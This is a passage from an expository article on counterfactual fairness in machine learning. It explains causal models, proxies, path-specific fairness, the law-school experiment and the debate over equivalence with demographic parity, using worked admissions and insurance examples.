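# Counterfactual fairness in machine learning: definition, testing, and relation to robustness

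## What are a protected attribute, a counterfactual and a perturbation?

An automated decision about a person is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision as a member of a different group, such as another race or sex, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed this criterion for machine-learning predictions in areas such as lending, insurance, hiring and policing. To test for it, an auditor alters a copy of a person's data and runs the system again. Engineers who study robustness do something similar for a different reason. They make small changes to an input, such as adding noise to a photograph, and check whether the output changes. It is debatable whether a failure of counterfactual fairness is also a failure of robustness, and discussing the question requires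 terms from both fields.

### Classifiers and protected attributes

A classifier is a function that takes recorded facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns one of a few labels, such as "accept" or "reject". Most classifiers compute a number, called the score, and compare it with a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses body mass index as an example. The score is weight divided by the square of height, and a threshold of 30 turns it into a crude prediction about diabetes. The inputs at which the label switches form the decision boundary, which here is a curve in the plane of heights and weights. In machine learning, a training algorithm fits the scoring formula to past cases with known outcomes.

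Suppose an institution knows each applicant's group A, which is 0 or 1, and test score X. Classifier P accepts anyone whose X is at least 6, regardless of group. Classifier Q accepts anyone for whom X - 2A is at least 4, so it takes two points off the scores of group 1 before applying the threshold. P rejects an applicant with A = 0 and X = 5, while Q accepts them.

The protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. The choice of attributes comes from outside the mathematics, usually from law. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, though the exact list varies by statute.

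### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

One remedy is to leave A out of the inputs. Kusner and colleagues call this fairness through unawareness. Under this definition, an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. P meets the definition and Q does not.

Suppose the test score is X = U + 2A, where U is whatever the applicant brings to the test regardless of group. Nobody observes U, and membership of group 1 adds two points, perhaps through better schools. Two applicants with U = 5, one from each group, score 5 and 7. P rejects the first and accepts the second, although it has no access to A. Q subtracts 2A to recover U, which requires knowing the applicant's group, and accepts both.

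Kusner and colleagues give a car insurance example in which leaving race out of the pricing model makes it unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone therefore overcharges them, even though it doesn't use race. In a linear version of the example, an insurer that uses both color and race can separate the preference for red linked to aggression from the preference linked to race, which removes the overcharge.

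Features that carry information about a protected attribute are called proxies. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes them as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness" and cites redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighborhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. Even weak proxies can matter in combination. *Classification* reports that visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States, and a browsing history contains hundreds of such hints. If a classifier used the attribute when it was available, retraining without it tends to produce nearly the same function from the remaining features.

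Deleting the protected attribute hides it better in some datasets than in others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models to predict the protected attribute from everything else in a dataset. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a standard census dataset, and 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays, where deleting the column hides almost nothing. It was only 0.69 for race in the records behind COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, so deleting the column there hides a fair amount.

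In a simulation in the Stanford MSE 125 text, deleting the group variable alone would shrink the gap between groups by more than half, but a proxy would preserve the rest. The simulation has 5,000 imaginary borrowers, each with a group, an ability to repay, and a proxy resembling a ZIP code that depends on both. A model with all three inputs gives average predictions that differ by 0.105 between the groups. Based on the simulation's equations, dropping only the group would reduce that difference to roughly 0.04. A model with only the proxy gives a larger difference, 0.147, because it lacks the ability variable as well as the group.

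It is hard to write a rule for deleting the proxies as well. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that nearly every variable in common use correlates with group membership to some degree, and that some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a COMPAS score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose. Even so, the law sometimes requires unawareness. US credit rules bar protected attributes from the inputs of a credit-scoring model, which would prevent a lender from using a rule like Q.

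Because the list of inputs shows so little about whether a model is fair, much of the field compares outputs by group. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favorable predictions across groups. Equalized odds requires equal error rates, so that among people with the same true outcome, each group gets favorable predictions equally often. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that such criteria generally cannot all hold at once. These criteria also describe populations, whereas the applicant with the score of 5 may want to know whether they would have been admitted if they had belonged to the other group.

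### Causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model describes what group membership changes. Kusner and colleagues write it as (U, V, F), where U is a set of background variables that nothing in the model causes, V is a set of observable variables, and F is a set of functions, one for each observable variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and its background factors. The applicant model has two observable variables, A and X, where X = U + 2A and A is determined only by its own background factor.

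Every such model has a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Here the graph is a single arrow from A to X. A variable is a descendant of A if you can reach it from A by following arrows. X is a descendant of A, and if the institution used X to decide who gets an interview, the interview would be a descendant too. U is not a descendant, because no arrow leads to it from A.

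The equations also determine what happens when someone intervenes to set a variable's value. The intervention replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing the value, which is all a table of correlations covers. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. A low gauge reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge so that it reads zero does not change that pressure.

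An intervention by itself describes what would happen across a population. If we set A = 1 for everybody, test scores become U + 2, with the same spread as U. A counterfactual concerns one person whose score is already on file, so it has to use what we can infer from the file about that person's U. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, interprets the phrase "had X been x" as an instruction to make a "minimal" modification to the model, just enough to make the condition true. The computation has three steps, which Pearl describes in terms of time: explain the past, bend the course of history, and predict what follows. For the applicant with A = 0 and X = 5, the steps are as follows.

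1. Abduction: work out the background factors from the evidence. The equation gives 5 = U + 2 × 0, so U = 5.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 1. The equation for X stays as it was.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model with the same U. X = 5 + 2 × 1 = 7.

The result, A = 1 and X = 7, is the applicant's counterfactual twin. An attribute flip is a cruder edit that changes the 0 in the file to a 1 but leaves the score at 5. Under this model, the flipped file describes a different person, because a member of group 1 with a score of 5 has a U of 3.

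In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case prompted by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, which is scaled from 0 to 1. The assumed equation is income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so abduction gives U = 0.2. If he had been an immigrant, his income would have been 0.7. The auditor then compares the fraud predictions for the two incomes.

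In both examples, the evidence determines U exactly, but evidence often leaves more than one value possible. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) allows abduction to return a set of possible values, and Kusner and colleagues use a probability distribution over U. If the file recorded only that the applicant scored between 4 and 6, U could lie anywhere in that range, and the twin's score could lie anywhere between 6 and 8.

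### Perturbations and local robustness

Research on robustness starts from the input and does not require an account of how it was produced. A perturbation is any change to an input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, traces the modern work to a 2014 observation that very small perturbations can change the predictions of neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified one but gets the wrong label. An attacker may search for one, but noisy sensors and dirty data can produce the same effect by accident.

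Closeness is usually measured with a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a change. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change to that image is the largest change in any single entry. The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that change (strictly speaking it is not a norm, though the literature treats it as one). Turning one black pixel white has an ℓ0 size of 1, the smallest possible, and an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 has an ℓ∞ size of only 0.01 but an ℓ0 size of 784. *FocusBranch* (2026) studies attacks that alter a few pixels and therefore uses ℓ0, while *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses ℓ∞, so the two papers treat very different sets of images as close to the same original.

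The inputs within a distance ε of an original input x form a ball, and ε is called the perturbation radius. A classifier is locally robust at x if it assigns every x′ with ‖x′ - x‖ ≤ ε the same class as x (*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, 2026). Some papers, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead define local robustness as every input in the ball receiving the correct label of x. The two definitions are equivalent when the classifier labels x correctly.

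For classifier P, distance is the change in the test score, and the applicant is at X = 5. A ball of radius 0.5 runs from 4.5 to 5.5, and P rejects every score in it, so P is locally robust there. A ball of radius 1 includes a score of 6, which P accepts, so local robustness fails. With a single input, local robustness at a given radius depends only on the distance from the applicant to the decision boundary.

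Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a classifier scores a 784-pixel image by adding some pixel values and subtracting the others. Raising every added pixel by 0.01 and lowering every subtracted one by 0.01 increases the score by 7.84, though no pixel changes visibly. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form of this calculation, which holds approximately for small changes when a network's scoring function is curved. Spot checks are weak evidence of robustness because random noise mostly cancels out in the sum, and the damaging pattern is one direction among a great many.

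A verifier is a program that tries to prove local robustness over the entire ball. It returns a proof, an input in the ball that changes the label, or no verdict. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls an input that changes the label a "counterfactual", but Pearl uses the word for something computed from causal equations. For the applicant at 5, a score of 6 is a counterfactual in the first sense, because it lies within a radius of 1 and P's label switches there. The score of 7 is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense because the causal equations produce it, and it would still be one if P's label stayed the same. In both cases, someone changes an input and checks whether the prediction changes, and here P's prediction changes both times.

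## What exactly does counterfactual fairness require?

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it treats each person and that person's counterfactual twin alike. Kusner and colleagues write this as an equation between two probabilities, and Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, restate it in a slightly lighter notation. For a predictor Ŷ, the equation is:

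P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

It has to hold for every possible file (x, a), every prediction y, and every value a′ that the protected attribute can take.

### Reading the equation

Both sides of the equation condition on the same observed data about the person, written after the vertical bar. Abduction uses this data to estimate the person's background factors U, so the estimate is the same on both sides. Conditioning the right-hand side on A = a′ would instead describe actual members of the other group, whose background factors may differ.

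Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction that results from setting A to a′ and solving the causal equations again with U unchanged. Only A and its descendants can change. The intervention on the left-hand side sets A to the value it already has, so that side describes the actual prediction.

The applicant with A = 0 and X = 5 has a twin with A = 1 and X = 7. P ignores A but is counterfactually unfair, because the probability of acceptance is 0 for the applicant and 1 for the twin. Q computes 5 - 0 = 5 for the applicant and 7 - 2 = 5 for the twin, and accepts both. Every other applicant also gets the same decision from Q as their twin, because X - 2A = U + 2A - 2A = U, which is the same for both. Q is therefore counterfactually fair, even though it uses both A and X, a descendant of A.

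P gives most people the same answer as their twins. The answers differ only for people whose U is at least 4 and below 6, who pass the threshold with the two extra points and miss it without them. But the equation has to hold for every file, so one such person makes P unfair.

The equation compares probabilities because a file may leave U uncertain, in which case the twin could have any of several scores. If a rule computes its answer from the file alone, the actual prediction is certain, so the left-hand side is 0 or 1. The right-hand side can match it only if every twin consistent with the file gets the same prediction.

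A randomized predictor can satisfy the equation even if it often gives a person and their twin different results. One example is a lottery that accepts everyone with probability one half, with a separate draw for each. The lottery fails a stricter version that Kusner and colleagues also consider, which requires the two predictions to be equal with probability 1. They prefer the original, partly because it is unclear whether independent randomness of this kind is unfair.

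### Why equal average effects are too weak

A less demanding criterion would leave individuals out of it and require only that

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)),

where do(A = a) means setting A to a for everybody. This has a real attraction. Researchers could in principle estimate both sides from a randomized experiment, without any claim about what would have happened to a particular person. Kusner and colleagues object that it constrains only an average, so a predictor could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favor of the other half.

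Loftus and colleagues give a minimal example of this, which can be illustrated with an admissions office. Half of all applicants studied arts and half studied sciences, and group membership has no influence on the subject. The office accepts science graduates from group 1 and arts graduates from group 0, and rejects everyone else. If everyone belonged to group 1, it would accept the half who studied sciences, and if everyone belonged to group 0, it would accept the half who studied arts. The average effect of A is therefore zero, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

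Counterfactual fairness rules this out if the file records the subject, because the two sides of the equation are then 0 and 1. If the office knew the subject but the file did not contain it, both sides would equal one half, so the rule would satisfy counterfactual fairness but fail the stricter version.

Comparing people with the same score does not solve the problem, because the comparison is between different people. Among applicants with a score of 5, those in group 0 have U = 5 and those in group 1 have U = 3. Q accepts the former and rejects the latter, whereas P treats both groups the same. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the equation X = A + U, noting that a counterfactually fair predictor will generally show an effect of A among people who share a value of X. Loftus and colleagues add that this comparison is hard to justify, since no individual's X would stay fixed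 if their A changed.

### Non-descendants are safe, but descendants are not forbidden

Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor that is a function only of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. The proof follows the three steps of the counterfactual computation.

1. Let W be a non-descendant of A. The equation for W cannot contain A or any descendant of A, since W would then be a descendant itself. The same applies to the equations for the causes of W, and for their causes, all the way back to the background factors.
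2. Abduction gives the same distribution of U on both sides of the fairness equation, because both sides condition on the same file.
3. Replacing the equation for A with A = a or with A = a′ leaves every equation behind W untouched. W therefore has the same distribution on both sides, and so does any function of W and other non-descendants.

A counterfactually fair predictor can use a descendant of A as an input if its overall dependence on A cancels out, so the converse of the lemma is false. Q is a counterexample because it subtracts 2A, which cancels the 2A inside X. Kusner and colleagues warn that such cancellation will not happen in general, so they recommend the lemma as the most straightforward route.

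A weaker form of the converse holds for rules that use only the information in the file. The prediction such a rule would make for a person if A were 0 depends only on that person's background factors. If the rule is fair, this prediction equals the actual one. So a fair rule may take descendants of A as inputs, but its output is always a function of the background factors.

The lemma also permits some inputs that look suspicious. A predictor could use a mother's race and still be counterfactually fair with respect to her child's race, because the mother's race is a cause of the child's race and not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is an incomplete list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of any attribute already on it.

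### The red-car case

An ordinary regression can produce a rule like Q without anyone designing it. In the car insurance example, U is aggressive driving, A is race, X is the preference for red cars and Y is the accident rate. Kusner and colleagues analyze a linear version:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Suppose the insurer fits a least-squares regression of Y on X alone. The prediction is λX, where λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U), and v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. If A is 0 or 1, a person's X differs from their twin's by α, so the two predictions differ by λα. This difference is nonzero whenever race affects color preference and aggression affects both color and accidents, so the prediction is counterfactually unfair.

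If the insurer uses both X and A, the regression gives (γ/β)X - (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. The coefficient on race cancels the effect of race on color. With α = 2 and β = γ = 1, the prediction is X - 2A, the quantity that Q compares with its threshold. If the groups are also equal in size and U has a variance of 1, the color-only regression has λ = 1/2 and gives twins predictions that differ by 1, although their accident rates are identical.

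Adding race to the inputs works there only because race has no effect on Y. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts arrests by neighborhood to decide where to send police. Segregated housing makes neighborhood depend on race, and neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, so Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and A will reproduce the θX term, including the part that comes from race, so adding race to the inputs does not help here.

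Even a perfectly accurate predictor can be counterfactually unfair. Suppose some employers are prejudiced against a group, and people without jobs are more likely to default on loans. A bank that predicted every default correctly would still predict defaults by some people who would not have defaulted if they had belonged to another group. Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, and it can conflict with accuracy whenever the protected attribute is one of the causes of the outcome.

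### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues turn the lemma into a training procedure called FairLearning, which needs a causal model as well as past cases. For each past case, the procedure draws several values of U from the model's distribution for U given that case's recorded data, and makes one copy of the case for each draw. It then fits a predictor of Y to all the copies, using only U and any recorded non-descendants of the protected attribute as inputs. For a new person, it averages the predictions over draws of that person's U. The protected attribute and its descendants help to estimate U but are not inputs to the predictor.

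The causal model can be more or less detailed, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that are not descendants of A. The modeler needs to know which variables A influences and nothing more. The trouble is that race or sex may influence nearly everything in a file, which leaves few inputs or none.
- Level 2 adds hidden variables that partly determine the recorded ones, such as a student's knowledge behind their exam scores. The file then gives a distribution over the hidden variable.
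- Level 3 makes the equations fully deterministic, for example by assuming that each variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term. Subtraction recovers the error, which becomes an input to the predictor.

The admissions example is at level 3, where subtracting 2A from X recovers U exactly. Each level extracts more information from the file than the one before, but requires assumptions that data can't fully check. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that if the equations have the wrong form, the estimated background factors may still depend on A. Unlike Kusner and colleagues, they add a penalty during training to reduce that dependence.

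### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 law students at 163 US law schools. The data contain each student's race, sex, law-school entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA), and average first-year grade. The task was to predict the first-year grade. The researchers trained their models on 80% of the students and measured the error on the remaining 20%.

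"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex affect the LSAT, the GPA and the first-year grade, which leaves no usable inputs at level 1. For level 2, it assumes that a hidden variable called knowledge, independent of race and sex, also affects all three scores. In the model, GPA and first-year grade follow normal distributions whose means are weighted sums of knowledge, race and sex, and the LSAT follows a Poisson distribution, which is normally used for counts. The predictor Fair K uses only the estimate of knowledge.

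For level 3, the graph drops the knowledge variable and gives each score its own error term. The error terms are independent of race and sex but may be correlated with one another. The researchers predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, subtracted the predictions from the actual scores, and used the residuals as inputs to a predictor called Fair Add.

The table compares these with two ordinary predictors. The error is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

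| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (level 3) | Leftover parts of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and Fair K's is about 6% higher, as one would expect given Fair Add's stronger assumptions. The comparison has no baseline that predicts the same grade for everyone, so it is hard to judge how much useful information the fair models retain.

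The researchers then tested whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair. They fitted the level 2 model to the survey and used it to generate two sets of students, one with the observed race and sex and one with race or sex swapped. The swaps were between Black and white, Asian and white, Mexican and white, and female and male. For each predictor, they plotted the distribution of predicted grades before and after the swap. A counterfactually fair predictor would produce matching curves.

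For the full model, the curves separated under every racial swap but not when sex was swapped. The unaware model showed a similar pattern with smaller gaps, so leaving out race and sex reduced the unfairness without removing it. Swapping sex had little effect on either predictor because it barely changed the GPA and LSAT scores. In the fitted model, the weights on GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the weight on the LSAT was 1.1 for both.

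This test has two limitations. First, the plots compare whole populations, while the definition concerns individuals. Two curves could coincide even if individual predictions moved in opposite directions, though that seems unlikely here because swapping people's group in the model shifts everyone's scores in the same direction. The second, more serious limitation is that the researchers generated the twins with their own level 2 model, which they assumed was true. The plots therefore show how the ordinary predictors would behave if the model were correct, but they are not evidence that it correctly describes law schools.

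Kusner and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that researchers in causal inference routinely test algorithms on simulations where the assumptions hold. A conference reviewer of their paper still wanted experiments in which the assumptions failed, for instance because of measurement error. Another reviewer wondered whether the elaborate model was necessary, since removing race and sex from the scores by regression and then extracting the main common factor seemed likely to give much the same estimate of knowledge.

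*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses the same data to compare four predictors (full, unaware, random and counterfactually fair) under a different kind of counterfactual. In at least one setting, none of the four satisfies the paper's criterion, so passing one counterfactual test doesn't guarantee passing another.

### Allowing some causal routes

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the protected attribute on the decision as unfair, including some that many people would accept. In the fall of 1973, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective departments. If sex influences the choice of department, and the choice influences admission, then a woman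 might have been admitted had she been a man, and the process is counterfactually unfair. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own might still call the process fair.

Path-specific counterfactual fairness divides the causal paths from the protected attribute A to the decision into permitted and forbidden ones, and its test changes A only along the forbidden paths. Suppose A affects the decision both directly and through one variable X, and only the path through X is permitted. The test then uses the prediction Ŷ(a′, X(a)), in which the decision rule receives the new value a′ directly while X keeps the value it had under the old value a.

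In the admissions example, this reverses the results. Suppose the institution decides that the two extra points are legitimate because they reflect real learning at better schools. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 5 then keeps the score of 5, and only the group changes. P rejects the applicant both before and after the change, so it passes. Q accepts the applicant before the change but computes 5 - 2 = 3 afterward and rejects, so it fails. When only the direct path is forbidden, the altered input is the same as an attribute flip. The choice between P and Q therefore depends on whether the two points are an unfair advantage, which cannot be determined from the data.

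Several groups developed this idea at around the same time. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable "resolving" if A influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if some path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They also describe a more permissive approach that forbids only paths through specified proxies, such as a person's name. The fair predictor in their linear example has the form λ(X - βP), where P is the proxy and β is its effect on X, so it subtracts the proxy's influence much as Q subtracts 2A. Their criteria use interventions on populations, and they acknowledge that asking what would have happened to a particular person requires counterfactuals.

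Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along forbidden paths, and find support for this in US case law. An appeals court described the central question in employment discrimination as whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or age and "everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser take the quoted phrase to mean holding a candidate's qualifications at their actual values. Which paths to forbid depends on the setting. A path from gender to a hiring decision through a strength test may be legitimate in construction, but not in accounting.

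Their method fits a model while keeping the average effect along the forbidden paths within chosen limits. On the COMPAS data, they allowed race to affect predictions through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, changing race from white to Black multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, a smaller loss than dropping race, which gave 64.0%. On the Adult census data, they forbade both the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. The factor was 3.16 without the constraint, and the same limits reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

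Chiappa and Gillam object that Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over all the values the forbidden descendants could take, which discards information about the individual and can reduce accuracy. Chiappa and Gillam instead estimate the person's background factors and recompute the affected variables as if A had a baseline value along the forbidden paths. In a linear model, this means subtracting the unfair part of each variable and keeping the rest. On the Adult data with the same attributes, their fair predictions were 79% to 80% accurate at intermediate stages of training. With more training, the penalty lowered accuracy to 74%, still above the 72% from Nabi and Shpitser's method. Chiappa and Gillam describe 74% as the level of a dummy classifier.

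The method can be hard to apply when permitted and forbidden paths share a variable. Loftus and colleagues imagine an applicant whose sex affects their choice of department and their funding, which also depends on the department. If only the effects through department are permitted, the test recomputes the funding for an applicant of the other sex who chose the same department. The version in Kusner and colleagues, which Kaddour and colleagues repeat in their survey, holds every variable that is not on a forbidden path at its observed value and recomputes the others.

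*PC-Fairness* (2019) measures the remaining effect among people who share certain recorded facts. It takes the probability of a given prediction when a change in A acts only along a chosen set of paths, and subtracts the probability of that prediction when nothing changes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that this path-specific requirement becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if the chosen set contains every path from A to the decision and the comparison uses everything recorded about the person.

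Researchers also disagree about whether the permitted paths should be permitted. Loftus and colleagues quote the original Berkeley researchers, who concluded that women's socialization steered them toward crowded and poorly funded fields. On that reading, the choice of department is itself a product of unequal treatment, and a test that permits the path through department choice will miss that unfairness.

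### A tolerance for small differences

The original definition has no margin, so a predictor fails if a person's score differs even trivially from their counterfactual twin's. Russell, Kusner and colleagues introduce a relaxed version in *When Worlds Collide* because they wanted predictors that would be acceptable under several competing causal models. Exact fairness under every plausible model would, in the limit, leave only predictors that give everyone the same answer.

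When the causal model determines the twin exactly, a predictor f is approximately fair with tolerance ε if

|f(x, a) - f(x′, a′)| ≤ ε

for every file (x, a) and every twin (x′, a′). When the twin is uncertain, the difference must stay within ε with probability at least 1 - δ, given the file. Setting ε to 0 in the deterministic case gives back the original definition. Setting both ε and δ to 0 in the uncertain case gives the stricter version, where the two predictions must be equal and not merely have the same distribution.

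To train such a predictor, Russell and colleagues add a penalty for each causal model in which the predictions for a person and their counterfactual twin differ by more than ε. The penalty grows with the excess over ε, and its weight controls the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

A tolerance is useful mainly for scores and probabilities. Accept-or-reject predictions, coded as 1 and 0, either match or differ by 1, so any ε below 1 has the same effect as ε = 0. The test score that P uses differs by 2 between twins, so it would need an ε of at least 2 to pass. Q uses X - 2A, which is the same for both twins. In the red-car regression on color alone, with the earlier numbers, twins' predictions differ by 1 and would pass with ε = 1.

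Here, ε limits how far the output may move, while the causal model fixes the change in the input. Robustness researchers use the same symbol for the perturbation radius, which limits how far the input may move.

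## Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

An auditor needs a causal model to test for counterfactual fairness, but only each group's acceptance rate to test for demographic parity. If the two criteria were equivalent, the auditor could skip the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the criteria are nearly equivalent and prove one theorem for each direction. Counterfactual fairness implies parity if the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, but parity implies counterfactual fairness only if the auditor can make up the causal model.

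### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Suppose U can be 3, 4, 5 or 6, and a quarter of each group has each value. Q accepts everyone whose U is at least 4, which is 75% of each group. Any counterfactually fair rule that works from the file alone also depends only on U, so if U has the same distribution in both groups, the acceptance rates are equal. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions for this implication in an appendix, where they described counterfactual fairness as a counterfactual analog of demographic parity.

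Rosenblatt and Witter point out that this provides a simple test, since a rule with unequal acceptance rates cannot be counterfactually fair. P fails this test because it accepts 25% of group 0 (those with U = 6) and 75% of group 1 (those with U of 4 or more).

The test depends on the assumption about U, which Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic consider implausible for most datasets (*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, 2022). In the law-school data, it would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, with scores indistinguishable from those of the women who did apply. But some might have been discouraged along the way. In the admissions example, suppose people in group 0 with U = 3 never apply. Q then accepts 100% of applicants from group 0 and 75% of those from group 1, although it still gives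 every applicant the same decision as their twin. Unequal rates are therefore evidence of counterfactual unfairness only if applicants from both groups have similar background factors.

Unequal predictions can also be a sign of a bad causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter refitted the law-school predictors and tested whether predictions differed between four groups defined by race and sex. They detected no difference for the level 2 predictor, which uses only estimated knowledge (p = 0.95), but found a clear one for the level 3 predictor, which uses the leftover parts of GPA and LSAT (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The level 3 predictor is counterfactually fair according to its own causal model, but that model assumes the leftover parts are independent of race and sex, and apparently they are not. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and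 Other Observations* (2024) that calling such a predictor counterfactually fair is meaningless if its causal model is wrong.

### From parity to counterfactual fairness

Consider a third rule, R, which accepts applicants with a score of 5 or 6 and rejects everyone else.

| U | Score if A = 0 | Decision if A = 0 | Score if A = 1 | Decision if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Reject | 5 | Accept |
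| 4 | 4 | Reject | 6 | Accept |
| 5 | 5 | Accept | 7 | Reject |
| 6 | 6 | Accept | 8 | Reject |

R accepts half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem nevertheless turns R into a counterfactually fair predictor. The proof treats the output of any rule that satisfies parity as the background variable and defines a new predictor that returns this variable. R's output is independent of the group, as a background variable should be, and in the new model a change of group doesn't affect it. The new predictor therefore counts as counterfactually fair, although it makes the same decisions as R.

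Rosenblatt and Witter call this modification trivial. They say it applies when nobody has specified a causal model, and they cite an earlier proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone has. Silva objects that the equivalence proof confuses a mathematical construct with a cause, since it doesn't show that the new "background variable" helps to produce anyone's test score. An auditor who believes that X = U + 2A can't use the theorem to conclude that R is counterfactually fair. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still relies on the claim of equivalence to dismiss counterfactual fairness for the same reasons as demographic parity.

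No real institution would use R, but Silva's own counterexample is a more sensible rule that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If scores are normally distributed, this rule satisfies parity. Silva supposes that group membership is as good as random and that each person has two potential scores, one for each group, with a correlation of ρ. If ρ = 1, everyone has the same standing as their twin, and the rule is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, the twin of someone two standard deviations above their group's average is, on average, only one above the other group's average, and has a 12% chance of being below it. Even a randomized experiment could not determine ρ, because each person takes the test as a member of only one group.

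The admissions data have the same problem. Scores run from 3 to 6 in group 0 and from 5 to 8 in group 1, which fits X = U + 2A. The scores fit equally well if X = U in group 0 and X = 11 - U in group 1, so that the strongest people in one group would have been the weakest in the other. Under that second model, R is counterfactually fair and Q is not. The model is implausible for a school test, but we can't reject it from the scores alone, only from what we know about tests.

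Silva grants that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. Suppose X equals A plus an error term that stays the same whichever group the person is in, and the predictor is a linear function of A and X. Enforcing parity then makes the predictor depend only on the error term. The predictor's linearity matters because R satisfies parity under an equation of this kind but is still unfair.

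Group rates put some limits on how many individual decisions depend on the group. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) work out which causal models are compatible with given rates of a yes-or-no outcome. If the acceptance rates are r₀ and r₁, and the groups have the same background factors, their calculation implies that the share of people whose decision would flip is at least |r₀ - r₁| and at most the smaller of r₀ + r₁ and 2 - r₀ - r₁. For P, with rates of 25% and 75%, at least half of the decisions must flip. If a rule accepts 95% of both groups, at most 10% can flip. If it accepts 50% of both, anywhere from none to all can. They also prove that knowing only that decisions are independent of the group, without knowing the rates, gives no bound.

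Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments show that parity doesn't determine how individuals within a group are ranked. They compared how the level 2 predictor and two simple methods that adjust predictions to satisfy parity ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The two simple methods gave the same order, but the level 2 predictor gave a very different one.

### Which group statistics to compare

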